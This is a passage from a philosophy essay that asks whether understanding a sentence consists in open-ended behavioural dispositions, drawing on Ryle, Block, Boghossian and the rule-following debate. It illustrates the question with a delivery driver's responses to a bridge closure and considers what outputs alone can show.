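# Whether understanding is an open-ended set of behavioural dispositions, and what outputs can show about it

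## What it means to call understanding a disposition

Philosophers disagree about what a person has when she understands a sentence. Some say she has a set of dispositions, meaning that she is ready to act, speak and think in ways that suit what she heard. The technical use of the word "disposition" goes back to Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) applied it to understanding, skill and belief. Other philosophers think the suitable responses are effects of understanding, which consists in what the listener knows or how she processes the words. The disagreement matters in practice when someone must judge from answers alone whether a listener has understood, as teachers do with pupils and people now do with conversational AI systems.

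Suppose a dispatcher tells a delivery driver on a Tuesday morning, "The north bridge is closed until Friday." If she understands the sentence, she is ready to respond in many ways. She may take the south bridge, leave earlier than usual, or put off the parcels for the far bank until the weekend. She will warn a colleague who is about to go the wrong way. If someone asks whether she can cross, she will say no for Thursday and probably for Saturday. She can point to the bridge on a map, translate the sentence into Polish if that is her first language, and work out why there is a queue at the south bridge. She may ask whether the closure covers bicycles, or whether "until Friday" includes Friday itself. She will be surprised to see a lorry halfway across the north bridge on Wednesday, or to hear the dispatcher mention that he drove over it an hour ago. She may also do nothing because all her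 deliveries are on this side of the river, and she will have understood him just as well.

These responses have no physical shape in common. Turning a steering wheel, saying "no" and starting in surprise are alike only in that each can make sense for someone who has understood that sentence. Which of them makes sense depends on what the driver wants and on her other beliefs. If she thinks the south bridge is too weak for her van, she will not go that way.

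### One track and many

A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have it without ever showing it. A sugar cube that never gets wet is still soluble. The condition that sets off a disposition is called its triggering condition (or stimulus condition), and the response is called its manifestation. For the sugar cube, the triggering condition is immersion in water and the manifestation is dissolving.

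Ryle called dispositions like this single-track, because they show themselves in nearly the same way every time. He contrasted them with dispositions that can be exercised in a wide and perhaps unlimited variety of ways, which philosophers now call multi-track. He thought it would take an infinite series of if-then statements to unpack all that "gregarious" conveys about an animal. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, illustrates the idea with a bank account. A bank statement expresses the bank's readiness to honour payments up to a certain sum, to charge at a certain rate, to hand out notes from its machines, and so on through "an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens". It doesn't describe containers or machinery inside the building. The driver's dispositions are interlocked too. If she learnt that the bridge had opened early, she would at once lose both her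 readiness to say "no" about Thursday and her readiness to drive south.

Solubility is the usual example of a single-track disposition. Barbara Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, sets two conditions for being single-track. One conditional of the form "if x were S, x would be M" must hold, other things being equal, of everything with the disposition, and every manifestation of the disposition must be a case of x being M upon being S. Fragility doesn't meet both conditions. A glass may break when a spoon hits it, when it falls on the floor or when a soprano sings at it, and an old wooden chair may split when the temperature changes. A conditional about one trigger, such as a hammer blow, leaves out breakages that come about in other ways. A conditional that groups all the triggers together as "stress" is false of many fragile things, since a vase can go through a change of temperature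 unharmed. Vetter also argues that even the disposition to break under a blow is infinitely multi-track, because blows come in infinitely many strengths, and that the same holds of all but the most contrived dispositions. By that reasoning, solubility would hardly count as single-track either, since water varies in quantity and temperature.

The driver therefore differs from sugar in the variety of her responses, not in needing more than one conditional. In Vetter's cases, different triggers produce the same response, such as the vase breaking, whereas the driver's responses differ in kind. A single formula can also often cover triggers that vary only by degree. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes an electron as disposed to undergo a different force for each distance and each neighbouring charge. Coulomb's law states that whole infinite set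 of dispositions in one line, but nobody has such a formula for the driver. Her understanding is multi-track in the stronger sense that it involves many kinds of response, and it also looks open-ended, meaning that no finite list of the dispositions would be complete.

### When the conditional fails

The obvious way to define a disposition is with a conditional: a thing is disposed to do A in condition C if, and only if, it would do A if C came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. A glass in a well-padded box is a problem for this analysis, because it would not break if struck but still seems as fragile as it was on the shelf. The padding only blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass. Philosophers call such a disposition masked.

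The driver's understanding can also be masked. Panic or a severe headache may keep her from saying anything when somebody asks about Thursday. Ryle made the same point about languages, writing that we do not take back the claim that a man knows French on finding that he did not respond pertinently when asleep, absent-minded, drunk or in a panic.

Some philosophers still defend the plain conditional. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that the glass in the box is no longer disposed to break when someone strikes it, only when someone strikes it without the padding, and that the matching conditional is true. Kroll, in *Teleological Dispositions*, is unconvinced, partly because the reply makes it hard to explain why so many people have had the opposite intuition. A more common repair adds "other things being equal" to the conditional. But if nobody can say which other things must be equal,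 the claim amounts to "it would break unless it didn't", which is true of everything. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that a thing is disposed to do A in C if it would do A in a suitable proportion of the fully detailed situations in which C holds. This allows for a few padded boxes, and it is close to Ryle's remark that a person who knows French will ordinarily cope pretty well with most ordinary tasks in French. But it requires a way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of situations, which is hard to find. Toby Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, offers another analysis to deal with masks and multi-track cases.

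For understanding, this shows only that a missing response does not prove a missing disposition. A response can also occur without the disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that no ordinary blow would break, within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. If the dish is struck, it will end up in pieces even though it was never fragile. Similarly, a driver who knows no English might give all the right replies because a friend is whispering them through an earpiece.

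### Dispositions and capacities

Curare, a plant poison, paralyses the muscles. A driver with enough of it in her blood might hear the dispatcher, follow every word and be unable to move her lips. Whether she has a disposition to answer depends on how widely one uses the term. Ryle used it broadly, as U. T. Place (1998), in *Dispositions*, points out, both for what a thing can do and for what it tends to do. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, draws a line between a disposition and a capacity, and writes each of them as a series of conditionals. His subject is intelligence, but the distinction carries over to understanding. A disposition, to a first approximation, pairs inputs with outputs:

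- If input i₁ occurs, the system gives output o₁.
- If input i₂ occurs, the system gives output o₂, and so on, perhaps without end.

A capacity puts an inner state into each condition:

- If the system is in state sₐ and input iₐ occurs, it gives output oₐ.
- If the system is in state s_b and input i_b occurs, it gives output o_b, and so on.

Suppose the input is the question "Can you cross on Thursday?" and the output is "No". Under the first scheme, the driver has the disposition only if she would in fact answer "No" when asked. Under the second, she has it if she would answer "No" when awake, able to speak and willing to be frank.

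The paralysed driver fails the first and passes the second, and so does an unwilling one. Suppose that she is on bad terms with the dispatcher and pretends not to follow him. She is firmly disposed to answer the question about Thursday with "What bridge?" She plainly understands him, since she has to know which answers would give her away, but she would not count as understanding if understanding were the disposition to reply suitably. This problem does not arise if understanding is a capacity. One could say instead that spite masks her disposition to reply suitably. That sounds right for a passing mood, but it is more strained for a listener who has been paralysed for years or who means never to reply.

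A difficulty with the second scheme is deciding which inner states to include. For human beings, Block names beliefs, desires and working input and output organs; for a machine, intact fuses might be enough. He adds that a behaviourist, who wants to define mental states through behaviour, could describe these inner states in physiological rather than mental terms. But the scheme must exclude some states. A man who knows no English would answer correctly if his brain were in the state that two years of lessons would produce, though he does not understand the sentence now. In his survey of the word "can", Ryle distinguishes a man who can swim because he has learned and not forgotten from one who can swim only in the sense that he is able to learn. Understanding is like the first man's ability. The inner conditions must release an ability that the listener already has, and it is not obvious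 how to state that limit without using the notion of understanding. Block thinks that even the capacity falls short of intelligence, since a machine could have it by looking up stored replies.

### Knowing a sentence, taking it in, believing it

"Understand" can refer to something lasting or something that happens at a moment. Guy Longworth (2009), in *A Plea for Understanding*, uses Michael Dummett's terms for these, "dispositional" and "occurrent" understanding, and shows why both are necessary with the sentence "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat." Most people can't make sense of it when they first hear it. After some thought, they see that it is about a man so intelligent that one would not expect us to beat him. They had the dispositional understanding all along, but the occurrent understanding came only after they had thought about the sentence.

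In a later paper, *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, Longworth (2010) adds the state that a listener is in once she has taken something in. He also distinguishes the fixed meaning of a sentence from what a speaker says with it on a particular occasion. A stranger abroad who finds the bridge sentence on a scrap of paper understands the sentence, but he cannot point to the bridge or tell whether the closure is over, because he does not know which bridge or which Friday the writer had in mind. The driver knows both, and most of the responses in her repertoire depend on that knowledge. Those responses belong to the state she enters on Tuesday morning. Her standing understanding of English is instead a readiness to enter such states when people speak to her.

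Dummett attributes to Wittgenstein the view that someone who knows the language understands a sentence just by hearing it, without a separate act of understanding. Dummett objects that a sentence can baffle a listener at first and become clear only on reflection, after the hearing is over. Longworth finds the objection reasonable but not quite decisive, since a defender of the view can admit that something changes in the listener but deny that the change is a grasp of content. On the dispositional account, a natural version of this reply is that the change is in what the listener is ready to do.

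Understanding a sentence is also different from believing it. If the driver suspects that the dispatcher is lying, she may drive straight to the north bridge even though she understood him perfectly. In Ryle's example, a skater who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other people. Someone who understands "the ice is thin" but thinks it false need not do any of this. Several of the driver's responses, including the detour and the early start, also depend on belief, but she could translate the sentence or find the bridge on a map without believing it. She could likewise understand the command "Keep off the north bridge until Friday" and ignore it. For the detour to count as a manifestation of understanding, its conditional has to begin "if she believes him and wants to cross". This follows Block's second scheme, with a belief and a desire as the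 inner state, and it puts mental terms into what was supposed to be a description of behaviour.

### What understanding is and what shows it

Even if understanding consists in dispositions or capacities, it is distinct from the answers a listener actually gives. Block makes this point about the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If "intelligent" simply meant "passes the test", it would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed had failed for some extraneous reason. If it means "is disposed to pass", both questions are sensible, because a machine may pass by accident or fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Similarly, the driver's "no" about Thursday is some evidence that she understood, but she might have been saying no to everything that morning.

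The question of what understanding consists in (constitution) is separate from the question of what gives reason to think it is present (evidence). Given this distinction, the dispute about the driver comes down to three questions: what her understanding consists in, whether a purely behavioural description could capture all of it, and whether her behaviour can verify that she has it. An answer to one need not settle the others. For example, a philosopher could hold that understanding is nothing more than dispositions, that nobody could ever write them all down, and that two minutes' talk with the driver would still be enough to tell whether she understands.

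## The argument that the dispositions cannot be listed

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised an objection that is still a problem for anyone who wants to define a mental state through behaviour. In Block's example, a behaviourist says that wanting an ice cream cone consists in dispositions such as the disposition to grasp one when somebody holds it out. But a person who wants a cone won't grasp it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if she cares more about not owing the other person a favour. The behaviourist therefore has to mention her beliefs and her other desires, which are mental states too.

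Block thinks the objection is decisive against behaviourist definitions of belief, desire and pain, but he notes a limit to it. Someone with an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain can behave just as a person in pain does, but it is much harder to see how a desire to seem intelligent could give an unintelligent person a thoroughgoing disposition to act intelligently. Likewise, a driver who hasn't understood the bridge sentence can't answer every question about it correctly just by wanting to. So the objection counts against definitions that name particular responses, but leaves open whether a sufficiently complete set of dispositions would be enough for understanding.

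It also doesn't show that the set has no end. A behaviourist might hope to name all the relevant beliefs and desires and then define each of them in turn. To rule this out, one has to add that the relevant beliefs never run out and that no general phrase can stand in for them. These additions come from several places. Ryle had already written of an infinite series of conditionals, though his example was "gregarious". Quine, in a passage that Pagin (1995) quotes, saw no justification for collating linguistic meanings except in terms of people's dispositions to respond to stimulations that others can observe. That ties meaning to dispositions but doesn't say that nobody could list them. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argued that the relevant beliefs have no limit, but he was writing about what makes a word or thought mean what it does. Applied to a listener who understands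 a sentence, the combined argument goes like this:

1. Which responses suit a sentence depends on what else the listener believes and wants.
2. There is no limit to the combinations of beliefs and wants that can make a difference.
3. So no finite list that goes case by case is complete.
4. A finite description therefore needs a general clause to cover the remaining cases, such as "and otherwise responds sensibly" or "if nothing interferes".
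5. Nobody can say what that clause covers without using "understands", "sensible" or some other mental or meaning term.
6. So nobody can give a finite, non-circular specification of the dispositions, meaning one that does without all such terms.

### Varying the driver's beliefs

On Wednesday morning a colleague asks the driver, "Can I take the north bridge today?" The driver understood the dispatcher on Tuesday, believes him and wants to be helpful. The table shows what she will say as she learns more. Each row adds a belief to the ones above it.

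| What the driver believes | Her answer |
|---|---|
| The north bridge is closed until Friday. | No |
| The colleague has a permit that gets him past the barrier. | Yes |
| The permit ran out last month. | No |
| The foreman is renewing permits at the barrier this morning. | Yes |
| The repair crew took up the road surface overnight. | No |

In every row, she understands the dispatcher's sentence the same way and believes it is true. The right answer changes four times because of beliefs about permits and road surfaces, which the sentence doesn't mention. Other beliefs would change it too. If she thinks the dispatcher always mixes up the two bridges, she will say, "Yes, it's the south one that's shut." A change in what she wants can also reverse the answer. If she hopes her colleague will be late, she may say yes in the first row.

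Suppose that twenty yes-or-no beliefs bear on the answer, and that she could hold them in any combination. The number of combinations is

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Reading out the combinations at one per second would take about twelve days. With thirty beliefs it would take about 34 years, because each further belief doubles the number of combinations. These figures overstate the work, since some combinations are inconsistent and many lead to the same answer. They also cover only one question, and the driver is ready to answer many others.

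A million is still finite, and any one driver has only so many beliefs, so a complete table for her alone might be possible in principle. But a definition of understanding the sentence has to fit everyone who could understand it, whatever they might believe. The list of beliefs that could matter seems to have no end, since one can always add another foreman, another permit or another reason to distrust the dispatcher.

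### Ways of closing the list

"Responds sensibly" is the obvious way to cover the remaining cases. Block considers defining conversational intelligence as the disposition to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. He thinks it very doubtful that anyone could define "sensible" without begging the question, but he assumes for the sake of argument that someone can, which he calls an enormous concession to behaviourism. A sensible answer about the bridge sentence is one that makes sense coming from somebody who has understood it, so the definition relies on the notion it was supposed to explain.

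The condition "if nothing interferes" has the same problem. The driver's belief that the dispatcher mixes up the bridges might count as interference, because it keeps her from giving the usual answer. Her belief about the colleague's permit also keeps her from giving it, yet that belief seems to be information she ought to use. To tell which beliefs interfere and which she should use, one already has to know how someone who understood the sentence would respond.

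Instead of listing the dispositions, one could let other people decide whether behaviour is intelligent. Block suggests that the judge in the Turing Test does this, so nobody has to specify the behaviour. But judges make mistakes. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and it was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. The definition of intelligence is also circular if it relies on the judge to say whether the answers are intelligent.

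A community's dispositions can include mistakes, just as one person's can. Boghossian considers the view that the correct use of a word is whatever use the community is disposed to make of it. On a dark night he might call a horsey-looking cow a horse, and so might 17,000 people like him. On the communal view they would not be making a mistake, and "horse" would mean "horse or cow". Many human errors are systematic in this way, so agreement doesn't remove them.

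### Infinite, without a rule, or without a non-mental rule

"The dispositions cannot be listed" can mean at least three things, and readers can easily confuse an argument for one with an argument for another.

It can mean that the dispositions are infinite in number. This is probably true, but it is also true of much simpler things, such as Vetter's fragile vase. Simon Blackburn makes a similar point about a glass in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022): there are infinitely many places, times and surfaces at which it could break. Kripke denied that a finite being could have infinitely many dispositions, but little in the present argument depends on who is right. A short rule can cover infinitely many cases. For whole numbers, two equations give every correct sum:

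m + 0 = m
m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1

The list of sums never ends, and these two lines leave none of them out.

A stronger claim is that no finite rule covers the dispositions. This is mathematically possible. There are more ways of assigning "yes" or "no" to an infinite series of questions than there are finite rules in any given language, so most of these assignments have no rule. But nothing shows that the driver's answers lack one. She learned English from a finite number of examples and copes with questions she has never heard before. Her dispositions can also be described finitely. She is ready to do whatever makes sense, given her other beliefs and wants, for someone who has understood that the north bridge is closed until Friday. This description covers all her answers, though it doesn't provide a method for working them out.

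That description uses mental terms. The argument needs the claim that no finite rule can specify the dispositions without them. The driver's brain is finite, and a sufficiently detailed physical description of it might in principle determine everything she would do without using mental terms. But that description would include her slips along with her correct answers, and it would not fit a colleague with a different brain who had understood the sentence equally well. A non-circular specification has to pick out what all those who understand the sentence have in common, and leave out everyone else. Neither the infinite number of cases nor the example of addition shows whether such a specification is possible.

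### Boghossian's argument against optimal conditions

The best-known argument that it is impossible comes from Boghossian. He asks whether a speaker's meaning horse by "horse" could consist in a disposition to apply the word to horses. The cow on the dark night shows that not every disposition to use the word can count. A common repair is to count only what the speaker would do under "optimal conditions", in which she can't make a mistake. Boghossian writes the resulting requirement as a formula, where O stands for the optimal conditions, S for any person and R for any concept:

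O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

If conditions are optimal and someone judges that a thing is a horse, it is a horse. Fred Dretske proposed that the optimal conditions are those in which the person first acquired the meaning. Other philosophers proposed that they are those in which the person's cognitive mechanisms are working as they are supposed to, according to evolutionary biology.

Boghossian requires any such proposal to specify conditions that exclude error, and to state them "naturalistically", meaning without terms for meanings, beliefs or other mental contents. He argues that no proposal can do both.

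Boghossian begins with objective properties such as shape. People usually think that a thing has its shape independently of what anyone would judge about it. For pain, by contrast, there may be circumstances in which a person's judgement can't be wrong. A theory on which every concept has optimal conditions treats shape like pain. He admits that this won't persuade anyone who doubts that wholly objective properties exist, so he offers another argument that doesn't depend on them.

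The second argument is about how people form beliefs. Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks, "Lo, a magpie." He might think this because he believes that magpies look like that, or that the only birds nearby are magpies. Or he might believe that whatever the Pope says is true, and that the Pope has said this bird is a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, Boghossian says, "just about any stimulus can cause just about any belief". This dependence of each belief on many others is called belief holism.

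Optimal conditions for "magpie" therefore have to exclude every set of background beliefs that could lead someone from a non-magpie to the thought of a magpie. There seems to be a potential infinity of these sets, and the beliefs in them have nothing obvious in common except what they are about and what follows from them. Excluding them in naturalistic terms would require a naturalistic account of what makes something a belief with a certain content, which is what the dispositional theory was supposed to provide. Boghossian concludes that if we already had such an account, we wouldn't need the dispositional theory.

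The argument also applies to the driver. Suppose someone defines understanding the bridge sentence as a disposition to answer "No" about Thursday under optimal conditions. The conditions would have to exclude the belief that the colleague has a permit, the belief that the dispatcher mixes up the bridges, and every other belief that would properly lead her to answer differently. They would also have to exclude beliefs that could lead someone who had misunderstood the sentence to say "No" anyway, such as the belief that the north bridge fell down last year.

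### Miller's replies and later ones

Alexander Miller (2003) finds three objections in Boghossian's work. The circularity objection is that one cannot state the optimal conditions without mentioning beliefs and their contents. The open-endedness objection is that no naturalistic description can exclude a potentially infinite number of beliefs. The certification objection is that even if some naturalistic description did exclude them all, nobody could know that it did. Miller argues that all three fail, and concludes that philosophers must assess each proposal about optimal conditions separately. In the same symposium, Alan Weir tried to restore the credibility of dispositional theories by sketching a behaviouristic account of content.

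Miller had been less optimistic in 1997, when he distinguished only two objections, circularity and infinity. He thought then that a dispositional theory could escape the charge of circularity by borrowing a method from David Lewis. One collects the commonplaces that connect mental states with one another, with what people perceive and with what they do, for example that people who want to cross a river and believe a bridge is closed tend to look for another way over. Call the whole collection T(belief, desire, understanding). One then replaces each mental term with a variable and says that some states x, y and z are related to each other, to stimuli and to behaviour in the way the collection describes:

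∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z)

A person who understands is then someone in the state that fills the place of z. The definition mentions beliefs and desires only by their places in the pattern, so it isn't circular even though it defines all the states together.

This would also answer Chisholm and Geach, who showed only that one can't define mental states one at a time. But the theory now describes inner states by their causes and effects, whereas Ryle's dispositions were not inner causes. Someone also has to write the commonplaces down, and according to Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, Miller argued in 1997 that the infinity objection returns at this point. For example, the commonplace that people who want to cross look for another way over needs the exceptions "unless they have a boat", "unless they have a permit", and so on.

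Podlaskowski proposes that a thought has its content because of a whole network of dispositions to use the symbols in it, rather than a single disposition behind each mental state. For example, a person may be disposed to infer one sentence from a second, and the second from a third together with a conditional. If finding magpie droppings leads her to think that there are magpies about, a disposition to apply one sentence has triggered a disposition to apply another. Podlaskowski argues that relations between dispositions can play the role that Boghossian gave to relations between beliefs, so the theory doesn't have to mention beliefs.

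This fits the driver better than a single disposition to say "No", because her readiness to answer questions, change her route and warn colleagues also forms a network. But the proposal still needs appropriate conditions. Podlaskowski says that without them nothing would settle which dispositions fix the content, or what counts as an error. He also grants that the conditions for each disposition should include the absence of interference from other dispositions, and he takes no side on which theory of these conditions is right. He has shown what a non-circular account might be built from, but it would still have to specify the appropriate conditions, which was the original difficulty.

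Souza Filho (2014), in *The open-endedness objection against sophisticated dispositionalism*, replies to the worry about infinity. He points out that a potentially infinite set may be finite. We can always think of another atom in the sun, but the sun has a finite number of atoms. Perhaps the misleading beliefs are also finite, but too many for us to survey. He also asks why naturalistic conditions that exclude two misleading beliefs could not be extended to exclude a third, a fourth and so on. He says Boghossian takes for granted that this process could never exclude them all.

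His other reply compares meaning with solubility. Common salt won't dissolve in water that is already saturated, and a potentially infinite number of other factors could stop it from dissolving, but we still call it soluble. Podlaskowski reports that Denis McManus made the related point in 2000 that every claim that holds "other things being equal" is open-ended in this way, so the infinity objection raises a general problem about dispositions, not a special one about meaning.

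These replies succeed against an argument that appeals only to infinity, because a single condition can exclude infinitely many things, as "no number above ten" does. A general anaesthetic would stop all the driver's misleading beliefs from affecting her answers, but it would also stop her from answering. The optimal conditions have to be selective, removing the misleading beliefs while leaving her understanding and useful beliefs in working order.

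The comparison with salt is less helpful here. Chemists can describe saturation and electromagnetic fields in the same physical terms they use to explain why salt dissolves, and they can often say why a new factor would interfere before testing it. But we recognise the beliefs that would mislead the driver by their content. "The dispatcher mixes up the bridges" and "the dispatcher is reading from last month's notice" belong together because of what they mean, and nobody has a physical description that groups them. This is the circularity objection, and Souza Filho allows that Boghossian's conclusion may be right even though the open-endedness objection doesn't establish it.

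A description might exclude all the misleading beliefs even if nobody could prove that it did. Scientists accept many general claims without checking every case. The lack of proof is an objection only if the theory is meant to give a definition that we could know to be correct by reflection alone.

Jared Warren (2020) has since tried to say what normal conditions are without mentioning meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone means addition by "+" if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. In normal situations she is clear-headed, and not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. "Stably" means that her proportion of wrong answers tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. Warren allows for error, and requires only that it be rational to feel nearly certain of the right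 answer.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller and Olivia Sultanescu reply with an argument that resembles the objection Miller rejected in 2003. Infinitely many other functions differ from addition somewhere. Someone who meant one of these by "+" might still give the sum where that function differs from addition, and would then be answering incorrectly. The description of normal situations would have to exclude every such possibility, and Miller and Sultanescu ask how it could do so without already saying that the person means addition. In *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, they explain that they are not relying on the mere logical possibility that she means something else, to which Warren could answer that a disposition may constitute a meaning without logically entailing it. They are asking what entitles him to say that conditions described without reference to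 meaning pick out addition.

Even if Warren's account works for arithmetic, it would not help with the bridge example. Few background beliefs affect how a sober, well-rested person adds 19 and 19, but a driver in the same state may well believe that the dispatcher mixes up the bridges, and she will answer accordingly. Neil could be just as clear-headed when he trusts a bad field guide and calls a currawong a magpie.

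### How much of the argument survives

The bridge table shows that responses depend on other beliefs and wants. It is plausible that the relevant combinations have no limit, though Souza Filho is right that nobody has proved it. It is enough that nobody could finish or check the list, because such a list would be useless as a definition even if it were finite. It is therefore reasonable to accept that no case-by-case list would work, and that a finite description needs something more general.

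The doubtful step is the claim that any description general enough must use mental or meaning terms. Boghossian shows that the obvious way to exclude misleading beliefs is to describe them by their contents, and that a dispositional theory can't do this without assuming what it is meant to explain. Someone might still find a naturalistic description that excludes them in another way, so his argument doesn't prove the claim. Lewis's method and Podlaskowski's network show that the description need not mention beliefs one by one. But neither supplies a specification for even one ordinary sentence, and Warren's conditions leave out the background beliefs that cause the difficulty.

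There is also reason to expect the difficulty to last. The driver's dispositions are easy to summarise in mental terms: "People tend to do what they think will get them what they want" covers permits, boats and muddled dispatchers, because it refers to the contents of beliefs and desires, whatever they are. Without that reference, the cases have no evident common feature and one can only list them. So there is probably no non-circular specification that people could write down and use, although this is a well-supported conjecture that has not been proved.

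### What can still be described

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, distinguishes several claims that a dispositional theorist might make, which differ in how much they need a definition. One is that "S means plus by '+'" has the same meaning as some statement about dispositions. Another is that meaning plus and having certain dispositions are the same property, and that we can know this by reflection. A third is that they are the same property but we could find this out only by investigation, as people found out that water is H₂O. The theorist might instead claim only supervenience, which means that there can be no difference in meaning without some difference in dispositions.

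The argument about listing bears mainly on the claims about synonymy and about what reflection can show. People who had never heard of hydrogen could not have given a chemical definition of "water", but the stuff in their rivers was still H₂O. Similarly, the driver's understanding might consist in dispositions that nobody can specify in advance. Supervenience is a weaker claim still, since it can be true even if nobody can explain how the dispositions settle the meaning. Boghossian rejects these weaker claims too, at least if meanings are determinate, but he needs other arguments to do so. One is that what a person means by a word explains why she is disposed to use it as she does, and nothing can explain itself. In 2015 he also draws a weaker conclusion than he did in 1989, that either naturalistic facts don't determine what we mean or what we mean is indeterminate.

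Someone who gives up on a reductive definition can still describe understanding in mental terms. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, thinks this is what everyday mental language is for. On his view, to have a belief or a desire is just to have dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. When we ascribe several beliefs and desires to someone, we are describing all her dispositions together, which he calls her "dispositional profile". A belief need not have its own separate set of dispositions. This would explain why the attempt to list the driver's responses for the bridge sentence alone was bound to fail. What she will do depends on her understanding in combination with everything else that is true of her, and a description of what she believes and wants can take account of this. Owens isn't trying to reduce the mental to behaviour, so Chisholm and Geach's objection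 doesn't undermine his account, which incorporates their point about the ice cream cone.

Examples are another way to describe the dispositions. A person who has read that the driver will take the south bridge, warn a colleague and be surprised by a lorry on the north bridge can usually work out what the driver would do about a wedding party due to cross on Thursday, even though none of the examples mentions weddings. The examples aren't a definition, and they help only readers who already have some idea what it is to understand a sentence. Most readers do, and a dozen examples are enough for them to predict many more cases.

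Purely behavioural lists are also useful when the background is fixed. If the driver believes the dispatcher, wants to be helpful and knows of no permits or exceptions, we can list what she will do: she will say "No" about Wednesday and Thursday, and she will point to the northern of the two bridges on the map. The list contains no mental terms, although the sentence introducing it does. Similarly, an examiner who writes a marking scheme assumes, without stating it in the scheme, that the candidates are trying to answer and have no strange beliefs about the question.

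## The view that understanding is this open-ended set of dispositions

In Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, a foreigner visiting Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. He expects one more building, but the University is just those places and people working together. Ryle thought philosophers make the same kind of mistake when they look for a mind behind everything a person does and is ready to do. On this view, the driver's understanding is the readiness to take the south bridge, warn a colleague and be surprised by a lorry, rather than some further thing that this readiness is a sign of.

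Nobody can list the driver's dispositions the way a guide could list the colleges. Ryle doesn't need such a list, because he is making a claim about what the driver has, not offering a definition.

### Why Ryle expected no uniform exercise

Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* that the ways people's higher-grade dispositions show themselves, which he called their exercises, are "indefinitely heterogeneous". Even hardness shows itself in several ways. A hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Jane Austen had to show the actions, words, thoughts and feelings of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a great many situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because no standard reaction would have captured it.

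According to Ryle, a disposition such as belief can show itself in many kinds of act, and philosophers go wrong when they expect only one. They assume that because "believe" is a dispositional word, there must be one kind of inner act in which a belief shows itself. A man who believes that the earth is round would then have to tell himself so from time to time, with a feeling of confidence. Ryle replies that this wouldn't satisfy us that the man believed it unless he also inferred, imagined, said and did many other things, and that those other things would satisfy us even if he never said the sentence to himself. Similarly, a skater who insists that the ice will hold has doubts if he keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle.

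The same reasoning applies to understanding. Suppose the uniform exercise is a mental picture of a barrier across the north bridge. The driver might have the picture and still tell everyone that they can cross on Thursday, or she might picture nothing and cope perfectly well. The picture is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding, and the same is true of a feeling of having understood the words.

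This leaves open whether some other inner operation makes the difference. Ryle's main argument against this idea is a regress. Suppose that a performance is intelligent only because the person first considered a suitable rule. People can also consider rules well or badly, since they have to pick the relevant one out of thousands and see how it applies. Considering the rule intelligently would then require considering another rule first, and so on without end. If the driver understood the dispatcher only by consulting an inner translation of his words, she would have to understand the translation too. At some point she must be able to act on words without first translating them.

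The regress is a good argument against any inner item that the driver has to interpret, but not against a brain process that she never consults, because such a process could produce her responses without anyone having to understand it.

Ryle also answers the worry that nobody could be ready for endlessly many situations. A careful driver "has not foreseen the runaway donkey, yet he is not unprepared for it". He is ready without carrying a list of emergencies in his head, and his readiness shows in how he handles the controls even when nothing is happening.

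Ryle treats understanding as part of knowing how to do things. A person who knows how to tie a clove-hitch uses that knowledge when she ties one, imagines tying one, teaches a pupil, criticises a clumsy attempt, or works out what went wrong from a bad knot. "Understanding" names some of the uses of that knowledge that require no string. To understand someone else's attempt, she doesn't need to be as skilled as they are or able to put the method into words. Similarly, the driver understands the dispatcher's sentence using much the same knowledge of English that she would use to pass the news on.

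### The dispute over Ryle's behaviourism

Philosophers usually classify Ryle as a behaviourist who thought that statements about minds could be translated, without loss of meaning, into statements about what people would do in various circumstances. If he did, the argument about listing refutes him, because the translation would never end and its exceptions would mention the person's other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that this reading is wrong. Ryle compared a law of nature to a season ticket because it entitles us to move from one fact to another. He thought that "Jones believes the earth is round" similarly entitles us to expect an open-ended range of inferences, imaginings, remarks and actions from Jones, but it doesn't state them and couldn't.

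That range also includes things that nobody else can observe. Ryle accepted that people talk to themselves silently and hear tunes in their heads. He objected to the idea that everything mental is hidden in this way, because then nobody could ever tell whether another person was vain, clever or in pain, and people do tell such things every day. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett agrees that Ryle wasn't trying to give definitions. A bank can spell out its dispositions towards a customer completely, as the law requires, but Dennett credits Ryle with knowing better than to define vanity or wit by inputs and outputs.

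Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, finds the case less clear. Ryle plays down conscious experience and sometimes seems to suggest that we could do without it. Stuart Hampshire, one of his earliest critics, complained in 1950 of an "ambiguity of purpose" on this point. Ryle's text supports the encyclopedia's reading on translation, since he offers no translation and says that the series of conditionals would be infinite. But he still has to explain how anyone knows what comes next in a list that ends with "and so on indefinitely".

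### Stereotypes without a complete list

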